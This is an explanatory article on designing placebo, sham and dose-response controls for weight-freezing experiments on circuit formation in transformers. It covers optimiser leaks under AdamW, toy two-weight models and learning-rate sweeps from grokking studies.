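# Placebo and dose-response controls for freezing experiments on circuit formation

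## What a freezing experiment measures, and what else can cause a delay

Researchers use freezing experiments to study how a neural network acquires an ability. They train the same network twice, once normally and once with some of its weights held fixed for all or part of training, then check whether the ability still appears in the second run and how much later. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by their internal parts. Freezing any set of weights may slow learning because fewer weights are free to change, so a delay alone doesn't show that the ability depends on the particular weights that were frozen. Much of the work in a good freezing experiment goes into separating this general slowdown from a specific effect.

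### Weights, heads and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network makes predictions on examples, and the loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Each weight has a gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimiser moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

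Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model predicts the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the design as a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its result back. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position it can read from, compares them, and copies information (the value) from the positions whose keys match best.

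A circuit is a set of network components, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example uses two heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reaches "Ada" again. A previous-token head in the first layer has already recorded at the position of "Lovelace" that the token before it was "Ada". An induction head in the second layer uses this record to attend from the new "Ada" to "Lovelace", and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. In general, an induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and this works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. In an ordinary transformer, the circuit needs two layers because the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has written.

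Induction heads form suddenly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference grew from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4 nats, and nearly all of that growth came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from longer context.

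The transition time is the first training step at which a chosen measure of the ability or circuit crosses a threshold and stays past it, so it depends on the measure. Barez and colleagues point out that exact-match accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, and that a sharp change in overall behaviour can come from many heads that each change gradually. A researcher who picks the measure and threshold after seeing the curves can change the transition time a good deal.

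### From timing to cause

If two things happen in the same window, that is weak evidence that one produces the other. Olsson and colleagues themselves noted that the models may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, and that induction heads may have been only one of the results. Removing a head from the finished model, known as ablation, shows whether that model uses the head, but as Barez and colleagues note, it does not establish that the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop. Establishing that requires interfering while the circuit is forming.

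Olsson and colleagues ran an early test of this kind by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. A head in such a model can search directly for "the position just after an earlier Ada" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. If induction drives the gain from context, one-layer models should now show the gain, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both results occurred. An earlier transition is hard to attribute to damage, which gives this experiment an advantage over any freeze. However, the change gives every head previous-token information for every purpose, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to induction. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium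 for small models and weak for large ones.

A freezing experiment tries to hinder a circuit's formation by holding fixed the weights of a target component, the part that the hypothesis says the circuit needs. A related method, clamping, forces chosen activations to set values throughout training. The delay is the transition time with the target frozen minus the transition time in an untouched run with the same seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. For example, if an induction circuit appears at step 6,000 in the untouched run and at step 9,000 with the previous-token head frozen, the delay is 3,000 steps. This may mean that the head matters for the circuit's formation, but the delay could also have another cause. If the frozen run ends before the circuit appears, the run is censored and gives only a lower bound on the delay.

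Lost capacity could produce the same 3,000-step delay. In a small model with two layers of eight heads, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and 64 numbers per head, each head has 4 × 512 × 64 = 131,072 weights in its query, key, value and output matrices. Freezing one head from the start removes a sixteenth of the trainable attention weights. The other seven heads in that layer then have to learn everything the layer needs to do, and they may learn to attend to the previous token later simply because they have more to learn.

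The freeze may instead have slowed optimisation as a whole. Early in training, models predict mostly from how common each token is, and induction comes later. If induction builds on that earlier learning, anything that delays the earlier learning also delays induction, and a freeze almost anywhere would delay the whole sequence. General harm is the delay caused by losing capacity or learning speed, regardless of which part the researcher restricted.

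Freezing also has side effects. A head frozen at its random starting weights keeps adding meaningless output to the residual stream, and the rest of the network has to compensate for it. Many training programs clip gradients, shrinking them all together whenever their combined size exceeds a limit. If that total leaves out the frozen head's gradient, clipping shrinks the other gradients less. The code that sets up the freeze can also use up random numbers and so change the order of the training data.

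The untouched run cannot separate these explanations, because it differs from the frozen run in all of these respects at once. As rough bookkeeping, and ignoring interactions:

observed delay = specific effect + general harm + procedural side effects + chance

The last term can be large. Barez and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Frankle and colleagues restarted training from saved checkpoints with different random noise in the gradients. Restarts from early checkpoints could reach quite different solutions, while those from later checkpoints tended to reach similar ones. An early disturbance unrelated to the circuit may therefore make it form earlier or later. Training more runs without an intervention helps estimate how much transition times vary by chance, but it doesn't separate the other three terms.

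### Placebo, sham and dose

Medicine and neuroscience have long faced the same difficulty. In a drug trial, one group of patients takes an inert pill on the same schedule as the patients taking the drug, so that expectation and medical attention affect both groups alike. A neuroscientist who destroys a small region of an animal's brain may perform the same surgery on other animals without damaging the tissue (a sham operation), and may destroy an equally large region elsewhere in the brain in a third group. Pharmacologists give a drug at several doses and check whether the response changes with the dose. Olsson and colleagues compare their approach with neuroscience, where researchers watch brains develop, study patients with injuries and perturb brain function in animals.

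A placebo intervention in a freezing experiment is more like a lesion made elsewhere than an inert pill, because it does real harm. It matches the real intervention in size and side effects, but the researcher applies it where the hypothesis predicts no specific effect, for example to a first-layer head that plays no part in induction. If it freezes or trains the same number of weights as the real intervention, it is a parameter-matched control. When the match is good, subtracting the delay caused by the placebo from the delay caused by the real intervention removes the part due to general harm and procedural side effects. An equal number of weights does not guarantee a good match, because freezing a head that would have ended up doing almost nothing harms the network less than freezing one it would have relied on heavily. The researcher also has to choose the heads using an untouched run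 with the same seed, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training and none is yet "the previous-token head".

A sham intervention runs the full procedure at a setting that should change nothing. The code still separates the weights into groups, saves copies and applies scaling, but the scaling factor is 1. If the circuit still forms late, the procedure is causing the delay. A sham run will not reveal whether a freeze fails to hold the weights still; detecting that requires checking the weights directly.

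Dose is the strength of the intervention. In these experiments it is usually measured by the learning-rate multiplier, m, the factor applied to one component's learning rate. Normal training is m = 1, a cut of three quarters is m = 0.25, and freezing is m = 0, so a lower m means a higher dose. Plotting the delay against the dose gives the dose-response curve. A rising curve for the target doesn't rule out general harm, which also tends to grow with the dose, so the curve has to be compared with the placebo's at the same doses. The explanations differ in how large a delay they predict at each dose.

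### How to freeze weights, and how it goes wrong

To freeze a weight, the researcher has to stop the optimiser from changing it. Setting the weight's gradient to zero before every step is enough under plain gradient descent, where the step is the learning rate times the gradient. But most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, whose steps depend on more than the current gradient, so a weight can still change when its gradient is zero.

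Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight: M, the average of recent gradients (the momentum), and V, the average of their squares. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the update is

weight ← weight − η · M / (√V + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from the most widely used library for this work, the decay step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ), where λ sets the strength of the decay. The gradient does not enter into it.

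So two things can still move a weight when its gradient is zero. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* gives an example of momentum doing this. After two steps with real gradients, a step with a gradient of exactly zero still moved a weight from −2.6148 to −3.1908. The effect is short-lived because, with the usual settings, the momentum M shrinks by a tenth at each step. The leftover movement adds up to about nine ordinary steps.

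Weight decay keeps shrinking frozen weights throughout training. At PyTorch's default settings (η = 0.001, λ = 0.01), each step removes one part in 100,000 of a weight, which adds up to nearly 10% over 10,000 steps. *Spec2Weights* (2026) derives the same shrinking factor for weights that never receive a gradient because their input is always zero in training. Shrinking those weights doesn't affect the rest of training, but a frozen attention head is used on every input, so decay amounts to a slow, unplanned ablation of the head.

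This happened when Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, 2026) added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an existing model. At first they trained only the new tokens' rows in the vocabulary tables and meant to freeze everything else. Under AdamW the old rows drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps, and the score on HellaSwag, an English test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 71.5% to 34.0%. Raj and colleagues blame the drift, but it was probably not the only cause, since a later attempt that trained on Indian-language text alone still reached only 50.0%, and the score rose to 79.0% once they mixed in some English. They fixed the drift by saving the old rows before each step, restoring them afterwards, and checking that they matched bit for bit.

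PyTorch also distinguishes a gradient of zero from no gradient, which it represents as None. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimisers take a step when the gradient is zero and skip it when the gradient is None. PyTorch now clears gradients to None by default, but code that sets them to zero instead can spoil a freeze that begins mid-run. In another forum thread, *Trying to understand Optimizer and relation to requires_grad*, a user reports switching off a weight's gradient after training had begun and finding a zero left behind. According to the reply, weight decay can then still move the weight.

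| Method of freezing | Momentum still moves the weights? | AdamW's decay still moves them? | The averages M and V meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the gradient to zero | Yes, briefly, if the freeze starts mid-run | Yes, at every step | Fade towards zero |
| Set the gradient to None | No | No | Keep their old values |
| Set the learning rate to zero | No | No | Follow the current gradients |
| Restore a saved copy after each step | No | No | Follow whatever gradients arrive |

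The last column matters when the freeze is temporary. After a long stretch of zero gradients, V is close to zero, so the first nonzero gradient produces an outsized step. Kingma and Ba's bound on this step is about three times the learning rate at their default settings. Such a step disturbs the network just when the researcher is watching for the circuit.

A single attention head is also harder to freeze, because its weights are usually a slice of a larger matrix that holds several heads, and PyTorch can set gradients to None or learning rates to zero only for whole matrices. Restoring a saved copy of the weights works for a slice. Zeroing part of the gradient can also target a slice, but it is the only method in the table that lets frozen weights change.

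### Why the dose must act on the step

Multiplying the target's gradient by 0.5, 0.1 and so on gives a graded dose under plain gradient descent, where it is the same as cutting the learning rate, but it does almost nothing under Adam. Kingma and Ba explain that if every gradient is c times as large, M grows by c and V by c², so √V also grows by c and the factor cancels in the ratio M/√V. A component whose gradients are a thousandth of their normal size learns at nearly normal speed, and only a factor of exactly zero stops it (apart from the leaks). The dose-response curve would be flat until the factor reached zero, then change abruptly. A researcher could easily mistake this effect of the optimiser for a threshold in the circuit's development.

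The cancellation is imperfect because ε stays the same while √V shrinks. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) works out the effect for a method of training language models on people's preferences, and the algebra also applies here. If gradients are scaled by k, the step is 1 / (1 + ε / (k√V)) of its size without ε, where √V is the value before scaling. For √V = 10⁻⁶ and the default ε, cutting the gradient tenfold leaves the step at 91% of its size without ε, and cutting it a hundredfold leaves it at half. The real dose would then differ between weights, depending on the size of their gradients.

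Cancellation also takes time when the scaling begins mid-run. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a formula for a gradient of constant size that suddenly grows by a fixed factor, and the formula also works for a cut. With the usual settings, a tenfold cut late in training reduces the step size to about 11% of normal after 50 steps, because M adjusts quickly and V slowly. The step size then recovers to 16% of normal after 1,000 steps, 41% after 3,000 and over 99% after 10,000. Any delay found in such an experiment would come from a temporary slowdown that the researcher believed was permanent.

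Applying m to the learning rate avoids this, because η multiplies the step after Adam has done its division. For a slice of a matrix, the researcher can get the same effect with the saved-copy method, setting the weight to old + m · (new − old) after each step. In AdamW, both methods also scale the weight decay, because its factor is 1 − ηλ. At m = 0.1, the target learns and decays at a tenth of the usual speed, so a change in the circuit's timing could come from either the slower learning or the weaker decay. Raising λ to λ/m keeps the decay constant for every m above zero, but then as m approaches 0 the component stops learning and keeps shrinking, so the series no longer leads to a true freeze. Letting m scale both learning and decay keeps the series continuous down to an exact freeze, and a placebo component with the same m has its decay cut by the same proportion.

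## How large a delay each explanation predicts

With m acting on the step itself, a researcher can work out beforehand how the transition time should change with the dose. The answer depends on whether the circuit needs the target component or the intervention merely slows training in general. A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difference. Training has to make their product equal 1, and the loss is

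L = ½(1 − ab)²

The weights might stand for a previous-token head and an induction head, each nearly useless without the other. Both start at 0.01, so their product starts at 0.0001, and the circuit counts as formed when the product reaches ½.

### Two components that need each other

If the steps of gradient descent are small enough to treat as continuous motion, the two weights follow

da/dt = η_a · b(1 − ab)

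db/dt = η_b · a(1 − ab)

where t counts training steps and each weight has its own learning rate. Because of the factor b in the equation for a, and the factor a in the equation for b, each weight learns at a speed proportional to the other. While both are tiny, neither gets far, and the loss stays almost flat for a long time before it drops. With equal rates the weights stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

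du/dt = 2ηu(1 − u)

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), a study of networks without nonlinearities, gives the solution, an S-shaped curve. Setting u = ½ in it yields

T = ln((1 − u₀)/u₀) / 2η = ln(9,999) / 2η ≈ 4.6/η

or about 4,600 steps at η = 0.001. The same study found that the curve roughly fitted nonlinear networks learning the same task, although this probably depends on the problem.

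For unequal rates, the solution comes from Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, who analysed a slightly more general version of the model. They start from a quantity that never changes during training, δ = η_b·a² − η_a·b². With its help the two equations reduce to one:

du/dt = √(δ² + 4η_aη_b·u²) · (1 − u)

As long as δ is small compared with the other term, the product grows at a rate of 2√(η_aη_b), which depends only on the geometric mean of the two learning rates. Cutting a's rate to mη therefore multiplies the growth rate by √m, and the transition time rises as m to the power −½. Cutting both rates to mη multiplies the growth rate by m, and the time rises as m to the power −1. At m = ¼, the full equation gives a transition time of 9.1/η when only a is slowed and 18.4/η when both are. An unrelated weight c with its own loss, ½(1 − c)², appears in neither equation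 above, so slowing it does not change the transition time.

| m | Only a slowed | Both a and b slowed | Only c slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 46.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 40.5 | 461 | 4.6 |
| 0 (frozen) | 6,900 | never | 4.6 |

(Transition times in units of 1/η.)

The power law applies to the transition time, but not to the delay, which is the transition time minus the untouched run's 4.6/η. The delay for a grows from 1.9/η at m = 0.5 to 4.5/η at m = 0.25, and a power law fitted to those two delays would have an exponent of about −1.25. To read off the exponent, a researcher should therefore plot the logarithm of the transition time, not of the delay, against the logarithm of m.

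The choice of ½ as the threshold makes little difference. According to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the rapid part of the curve takes up a share of training that approaches zero as the starting weights shrink. Even with a start of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, training *a* at a quarter of the rate still roughly doubles the time to reach the threshold, from 5.7/η to 11.3/η.

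### Why a full freeze is off the curve

At m = 0 the growth equation changes character. It becomes du/dt = ηa₀²(1 − u), where a₀ is the starting value of a. Now b has to do all the work through a partner stuck at 0.01, and it must climb to 50 before the product reaches ½. That takes

T ≈ ln 2 / (η·a₀²) ≈ 6,900/η

which is 1,500 times the normal transition time. The −½ rule would give an infinite time here, so extrapolating it to zero fails. The true curve stays within 4% of the rule down to m = 0.1 and is 12% below it at m = 0.01. It levels off at the frozen value only when m is far below one in a million, and nobody would run doses that small. Nothing in the times at m = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 hints at 6,900/η.

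The formation time under a full freeze also depends heavily on the component's starting weights. If both weights start at 0.1, freezing a raises the time from 2.3/η to 68/η, a factor of 30 instead of 1,500. A full freeze mainly measures how useful the target's starting weights are and how well the rest of the network can work around them, while moderate doses mainly measure how much the circuit's pace depends on the target. It makes sense to run both but treat the freeze as a separate condition and leave it out of the fit.

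Unlike freezing, clamping speeds up learning in this model. If a researcher holds a at its final value of 1, b grows without a plateau and the product reaches ½ after only 0.7/η.

### The exponent depends on the optimiser and the circuit

Under Adam or AdamW, the size of the gradient cancels out. While a gradient keeps its sign and changes slowly, the weight moves by about η per step. The two weights then grow in straight lines, a ≈ mηt and b ≈ ηt, and their product reaches ½ when

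mη²t² = ½, so t = 1 / (η√(2m))

The exponent is again −½, although the mechanism is different. Allowing for the start at 0.01, the time is 0.70/η normally and 1.39/η when a learns at a quarter of its normal rate. Freezing a causes a much smaller delay than before, because b still moves at constant speed and reaches 50 in 50/η, about 72 times the normal time.

With three needed components and constant-speed updates, the condition becomes mη³t³ = ½, so when one of the three is slowed, the transition time scales as m^(−⅓). Slowing one component to a quarter of its normal rate then multiplies the transition time by about 1.6, compared with 2 when only two components are needed. Plain gradient descent on three multiplied weights does not follow a single power law. If the weights start at 0.01, training one of them at a quarter of the normal rate multiplies the time by 1.5. Training it at a hundredth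 of the normal rate multiplies the time by 3.0, whereas a −⅓ power law would predict 4.6.

The fractions ½ and ⅓ come from dividing the whole network's exponent of −1 among two or three equally important components. For a small cut, the effect of slowing every component together is the sum of the effects of slowing each one alone, so the components' exponents near m = 1 add up to the exponent for the whole network. An irrelevant component has an exponent of 0, and a component that sets the pace by itself has an exponent of −1. An exponent of −1 for a single target therefore doesn't prove general harm, and −½ doesn't prove that the circuit has exactly two parts.

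For an induction head, three may be a better starting guess than two. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) first studied a toy model in which three vectors multiply. Clamping one vector at its final value sped up learning but left a plateau and a sudden drop in the loss. The curve became smooth only when they clamped two. They then looked for the same pattern in a two-layer transformer learning to label images from examples in its context. Clamping the first layer's computation at the correct result shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. The curve became smooth when they also clamped either the matching of queries to keys or the copying of the label. They concluded that three subcircuits have to form: one that passes on the previous token, one that matches and one that copies. They changed activations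 but did not vary learning rates, so the −⅓ remains a prediction.

### When the prediction fails

The model assumes that nothing can replace a. Suppose instead that two pairs of weights can each supply the product, so the network needs a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. In the untouched network, the sum reaches ½ after 4.3/η. If a₁ learns at a quarter of its normal rate, the second pair compensates and the time rises only to 4.6/η. Freezing a₁ has almost the same effect. Attention heads can be interchangeable in this way, as Singh and colleagues found for induction heads, so a flat curve for one head may mean that other heads can replace it.

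Redundancy also affects when the untouched run generalises. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo p, where numbers wrap round after p − 1 like hours on a clock. Larger values of p allow more interchangeable ways to represent the sum, and networks trained with larger p generalised sooner after memorising. At p = 17 and below, they did not generalise within 50,000 steps. An experiment with several redundant components could slow them all at once, but the placebo would then have to be equally large.

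Learning-rate schedules also distort the curve. Many training runs lower η steadily to zero, and in the two-weight model, progress depends on the sum of the learning rate over all steps so far. The circuit forms when that sum reaches 4.6, or 9.1 if a learns at a quarter of its normal rate. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero and sums to 10 over the whole run. The untouched circuit then forms 27% of the way through and the slowed one 70% of the way through, a delay factor of 2.6 instead of the 2 that a constant rate would give. At m = 0.2 the circuit would need a sum of 10.1, so it never forms and the run is censored. A researcher can avoid this distortion by keeping the rate constant, or by measuring transition time in accumulated learning rate instead of steps.

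Competition between solutions is harder to correct for. If the target component also serves a rival way of fitting the data, slowing it can hold the rival back and make the transition happen earlier, which gives a negative delay. The two-weight model cannot produce a negative delay. In that model, slowing a also has the same effect as slowing b, but real networks lack this symmetry. Kunin and colleagues shrank the starting values of the embedding (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) in a one-layer transformer, which makes it learn faster relative to the other weights. The embedding held under 6% of the parameters, yet the change considerably shortened the time to grokking. In a network like that, slowing the later layers might not have the same effect as slowing the earlier ones.

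*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to predict the model size at which grokking begins, taking it to be the size at which the timescales of memorising and generalising cross. In its learning-rate sweep, only six of 25 combinations of prime and rate gave a usable comparison, none at the lowest or highest rate. The predicted sizes did not match the observed ones. A theory with two competing timescales therefore still lacks a tested rule for how the learning rate moves the transition.

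### Measured sweeps of the whole network's learning rate

The −1 rule for the whole network is the easiest part of the model to test, because testing it requires no hypothesis about circuits. Most of the measurements come from experiments on grokking, the sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. These experiments usually train networks on modular arithmetic.

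In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW on addition modulo 97. They ran five seeds at each of five learning rates and recorded the first step at which validation accuracy passed 99%.

| Learning rate | Mean transition time (steps) | Time × rate | Seeds that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 | 5 of 5 |
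| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.04 | 4 of 5 |

The third column rises sixfold, whereas it would be constant if the inverse law held. Truong and colleagues take the law as confirmed because a straight line of transition time against 1/η fits these runs with an R² of 0.92. R² is high because the slowest runs dominate the fit, and the fitted line gives negative transition times at the two highest rates. The law holds well between 0.002 and 0.001, where halving the rate multiplies the time by 2.1. The next halving triples the time, and the 2.5-fold cut from 0.0005 to 0.0002, which Truong and colleagues count as a halving, multiplies it by 6.8. The mean at 0.0002 is probably too low, since it leaves out the seed that never grokked. Truong and colleagues suggest that the network's size when it memorises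 changes with the learning rate, and that detecting the general solution takes longer at small rates. They did not test either explanation separately.

The learning-rate sweep in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) covers a much wider range and gives an exponent closer to −1. Xu trained two-layer transformers on six arithmetic operations at six learning rates, with three seeds each, for 108 runs. Four operations grokked at every rate, and the other two never did. For the four that grokked, the mean transition time fell from about 136,000 steps at a rate of 3×10⁻⁵ to about 200 at 10⁻². The time fell by a factor of 680 as the rate rose by a factor of 333, which gives an exponent of about −1.1.

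Other networks respond much less. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) reports median times to 50% test accuracy of 312, 174, 101 and 102 epochs (passes through the training data) as η rises from 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁴. Doubling the rate nearly halves the time at first, but the last increase doesn't shorten it. At 10⁻⁵, none of five seeds grokked within 600 epochs, though one that ran longer passed 50% at epoch 1,094.

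Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations of a simpler network without attention, with one seed each, varying width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay together. The fitted exponent for the learning rate was −0.50 ± 0.04, in a model that explained 73% of the variation. The true dependence may be steeper, because the fit excluded 59 runs that had not grokked after 150,000 steps, and low learning rates were probably overrepresented among them.

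| Study | Learning rates | Exponent for the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻³ | −1.6 (from the endpoints) |
| Xu | 3×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | −1.1 (from the endpoints) |
| *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* | 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁴ | −0.5 (from the endpoints) |
| Kataria | 10⁻³ to 3×10⁻² | −0.50 (fitted) |

Slowing an entire network can produce the same exponent that the two-weight model predicts for slowing one needed component. The exponent is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher has also varied the learning rate of that whole network over the same range. If that sweep gives an exponent of −1.6, slowing one of two equally important components should give about −0.8 for moderate cuts. If it gives −0.5, slowing the component should give about −0.25, and cutting its learning rate to a quarter would lengthen the transition by only 40%.

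Weight decay complicates these sweeps because in AdamW the learning rate η also sets how fast weights shrink. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved a linear model in which decay alone drives the slow improvement on new data once the training data have been fitted. The delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is momentum (the share of the previous step carried into the next) and λ is decay strength. Delays measured on modular addition followed this formula closely, with a log-log slope of 1.01. The formula assumes decay enters through the gradient. If decay acts directly on the weights, the factor 1 − β disappears and the delay is ten times as long at β = 0.9. Kim's theory does not cover Adam, but Schiffman's transformers behaved similarly when only the decay strength changed: the delay after memorisation followed λ to the power −0.95. A whole-network exponent near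 −1 may therefore reflect slower decay more than slower learning.

### Comparing the target's curve with the placebo's

A specific role and general harm both make the delay grow with the dose, so the shape of the target's curve helps only if the doses cover a wide range. Imagine a head that plays no part in the circuit but does a third of some earlier learning that must finish before the circuit can start to form. Slowing it stretches only that third, so the transition time becomes

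T(m) = T(1) · (⅔ + 1/(3m))

At m = ¼, the earlier-learning account and the −½ rule both predict that the transition time doubles, from step 6,000 to step 12,000 if the untouched circuit forms at step 6,000. At m = 0.5, their predictions differ by only about 6%. The difference is larger at m = 0.1, where the earlier-learning account predicts 24,000 steps and the −½ rule about 19,000, but a plausible change in either model could close that gap.

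A placebo at the same doses is much more informative. If the doubling at m = ¼ comes from a general slowdown, a well-matched placebo should double the time as well. If it comes from the target's role in the circuit, the placebo should cause a smaller delay, and the gap should widen as m falls. In the two-weight model, the gap between a and c grows from 1.9/η at m = 0.5 to 4.5/η at 0.25 and 9.5/η at 0.1. Real placebos will rarely have as little effect as c, because all heads share the residual stream and some earlier learning. The specific hypothesis therefore allows the placebo's curve to slope, but requires the target's curve to be steeper by an amount worked out from the whole-network sweep before the experiment.

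Random variation limits which doses are worth running. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, the transition time typically varied by 8% between seeds. Under the −½ rule, a multiplier of 0.9 lengthens it by only 5%, which would take many runs to detect, whereas 0.5 lengthens it by 41% and 0.25 by 100%. Very strong doses cause other problems. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, the standard deviation grew from about 9% of the mean at a rate of 0.001 to 29% at 0.0002, and at 0.0001 a run was censored. In the two-weight model, multipliers between about 0.5 and 0.1 avoid both problems. The lower limit is higher if an untouched network already needs most of the training budget to form the circuit.

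## Training with one attention head at a time

The two-weight model does not give the size of general harm in a real network, so researchers have to measure it. Singh and colleagues provided a rough measurement in 2024, when they removed attention heads that a network could do without and found that induction nevertheless formed late. They were studying why a network forms several induction heads when one seems to be enough, and did not intend the experiment as a control.

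Singh and colleagues used a transformer with only two layers, both attention layers with eight heads each. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the characters, whose label the network had to give. They drew new labels for every sequence, so the network could not memorise the pairings and had to find the answer in the sequence itself, an ability called in-context learning.

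For a long stretch the loss stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the value for guessing evenly between the two labels in the sequence. Then induction heads formed in layer 2, and the loss fell abruptly to almost zero. Singh and colleagues measured an induction head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight layer-2 heads ended up with some induction strength, and Head 3 (counting from 0) developed it first and most strongly.

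### Spare heads, after training and during it

Removing any one layer-2 head from the finished network made almost no difference, except for Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The heads were redundant, so removing them one at a time hid what each could do. Singh and colleagues showed this by keeping one head and removing the other seven. Head 3 by itself reached 98% accuracy, about the same as the other seven heads together, and Head 2 by itself reached 75%.

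Language models have spare induction heads too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes replacing the outputs of chosen heads in GPT-2 small with their averages. Replacing the outputs of the five known induction heads removed 60.8% of the model's gain from induction, and replacing those of thirty heads, including those five, removed 94.7%. The experiment also had good placebos. Five random sets of thirty heads, with the same number from each layer as the original thirty, removed a median of only 1.9%. These ablations were done after training, so they do not measure delay, but the same matching by layer would work for a freeze.

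Singh and colleagues then retrained their small network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one layer-2 head active throughout training. This is clamping, since it holds the outputs of the other seven heads at zero. All eight networks matched the full network's near-perfect accuracy on the training sequences, but they made the transition later, by an amount that depended on the head. Head 3 was the quickest. Head 1, which came second in the full network, was the third slowest on its own.

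The circuit formed in all eight runs, even though each layer-2 head was absent from seven of them, so no particular layer-2 head is necessary. Removing heads still delayed the circuit's formation, and a researcher who saw only one of these delays could easily have concluded that the circuit needed one of the missing heads.

Head 3 alone was slower than the full network, so the other heads must help, and the transition time is not set by the fastest head alone. Redundancy can have this effect even without a division of labour. In the two-weight model, for example, eight equal pairs working together reach the threshold after 3.6/η, compared with 4.6/η for a single pair.

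The harm was not proportional to the number of heads removed. When Singh and colleagues trained with Head 3 and any one of the other seven heads, the loss curve was almost normal. Removing six heads therefore did very little harm as long as Head 3 remained, but removing the seventh did noticeably more. This makes it risky to measure general harm for one number of heads and scale it to another.

### Using the eight runs as a yardstick

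The eight placebo delays differ, so a single placebo head would be a poor standard of comparison, because its delay might happen to be unusually short or long. A target's delay is more informative when it lies well outside the spread of many placebo delays. Even then, eight is a small number, because a target no different from the placebo heads would still show the longest delay of the nine one time in nine.

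Singh and colleagues repeated the single-head runs with five sets of starting weights, for 40 runs in all. They defined the transition time as the number of sequences the network had seen when its loss first fell below 0.4 · log 2, or about 0.28. Heads that became strong in the full network tended to learn sooner when trained alone, although the relationship was fairly loose. The starting weights may be an even poorer guide to which heads become strong. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a network with three layers of one head each, where any two heads can form an induction circuit. The rule that the circuit with the largest starting weights forms did not fully explain the outcomes.

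The eight runs are an imperfect guide to a typical freezing experiment. Each removed seven heads, whereas a freeze often targets one, so they probably overstate the general harm. But a frozen head keeps adding its random output to the residual stream, while a removed head outputs nothing. The number of heads may also change the shape of the learning curve. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), accuracy on a related task rose in separate jumps with one head and smoothly with several. When two curves have different shapes, the delay between them depends on the accuracy threshold, so the delay is worth reporting at more than one threshold.

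A circuit can form on time even when parts it doesn't need are removed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They proved that, under idealised conditions, training changes the model's weights in only 19 independent directions, and they found that three of these make up the induction circuit. When they let only those three change, the circuit formed on time or slightly early. The other 16 directions did not include a spare induction head, whereas the heads that Singh and colleagues removed were all potential induction heads. How much a removal delays the circuit may therefore depend less on how much capacity is lost than on whether the lost parts would have helped do the same job.

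This affects the choice of placebo. If the hypothesis is that the circuit needs one particular head, other heads that could do the same job are a fair comparison. If the hypothesis is that it needs heads of a certain kind, the placebo has to use heads of another kind, and it may do less harm because those heads would not have helped anyway.

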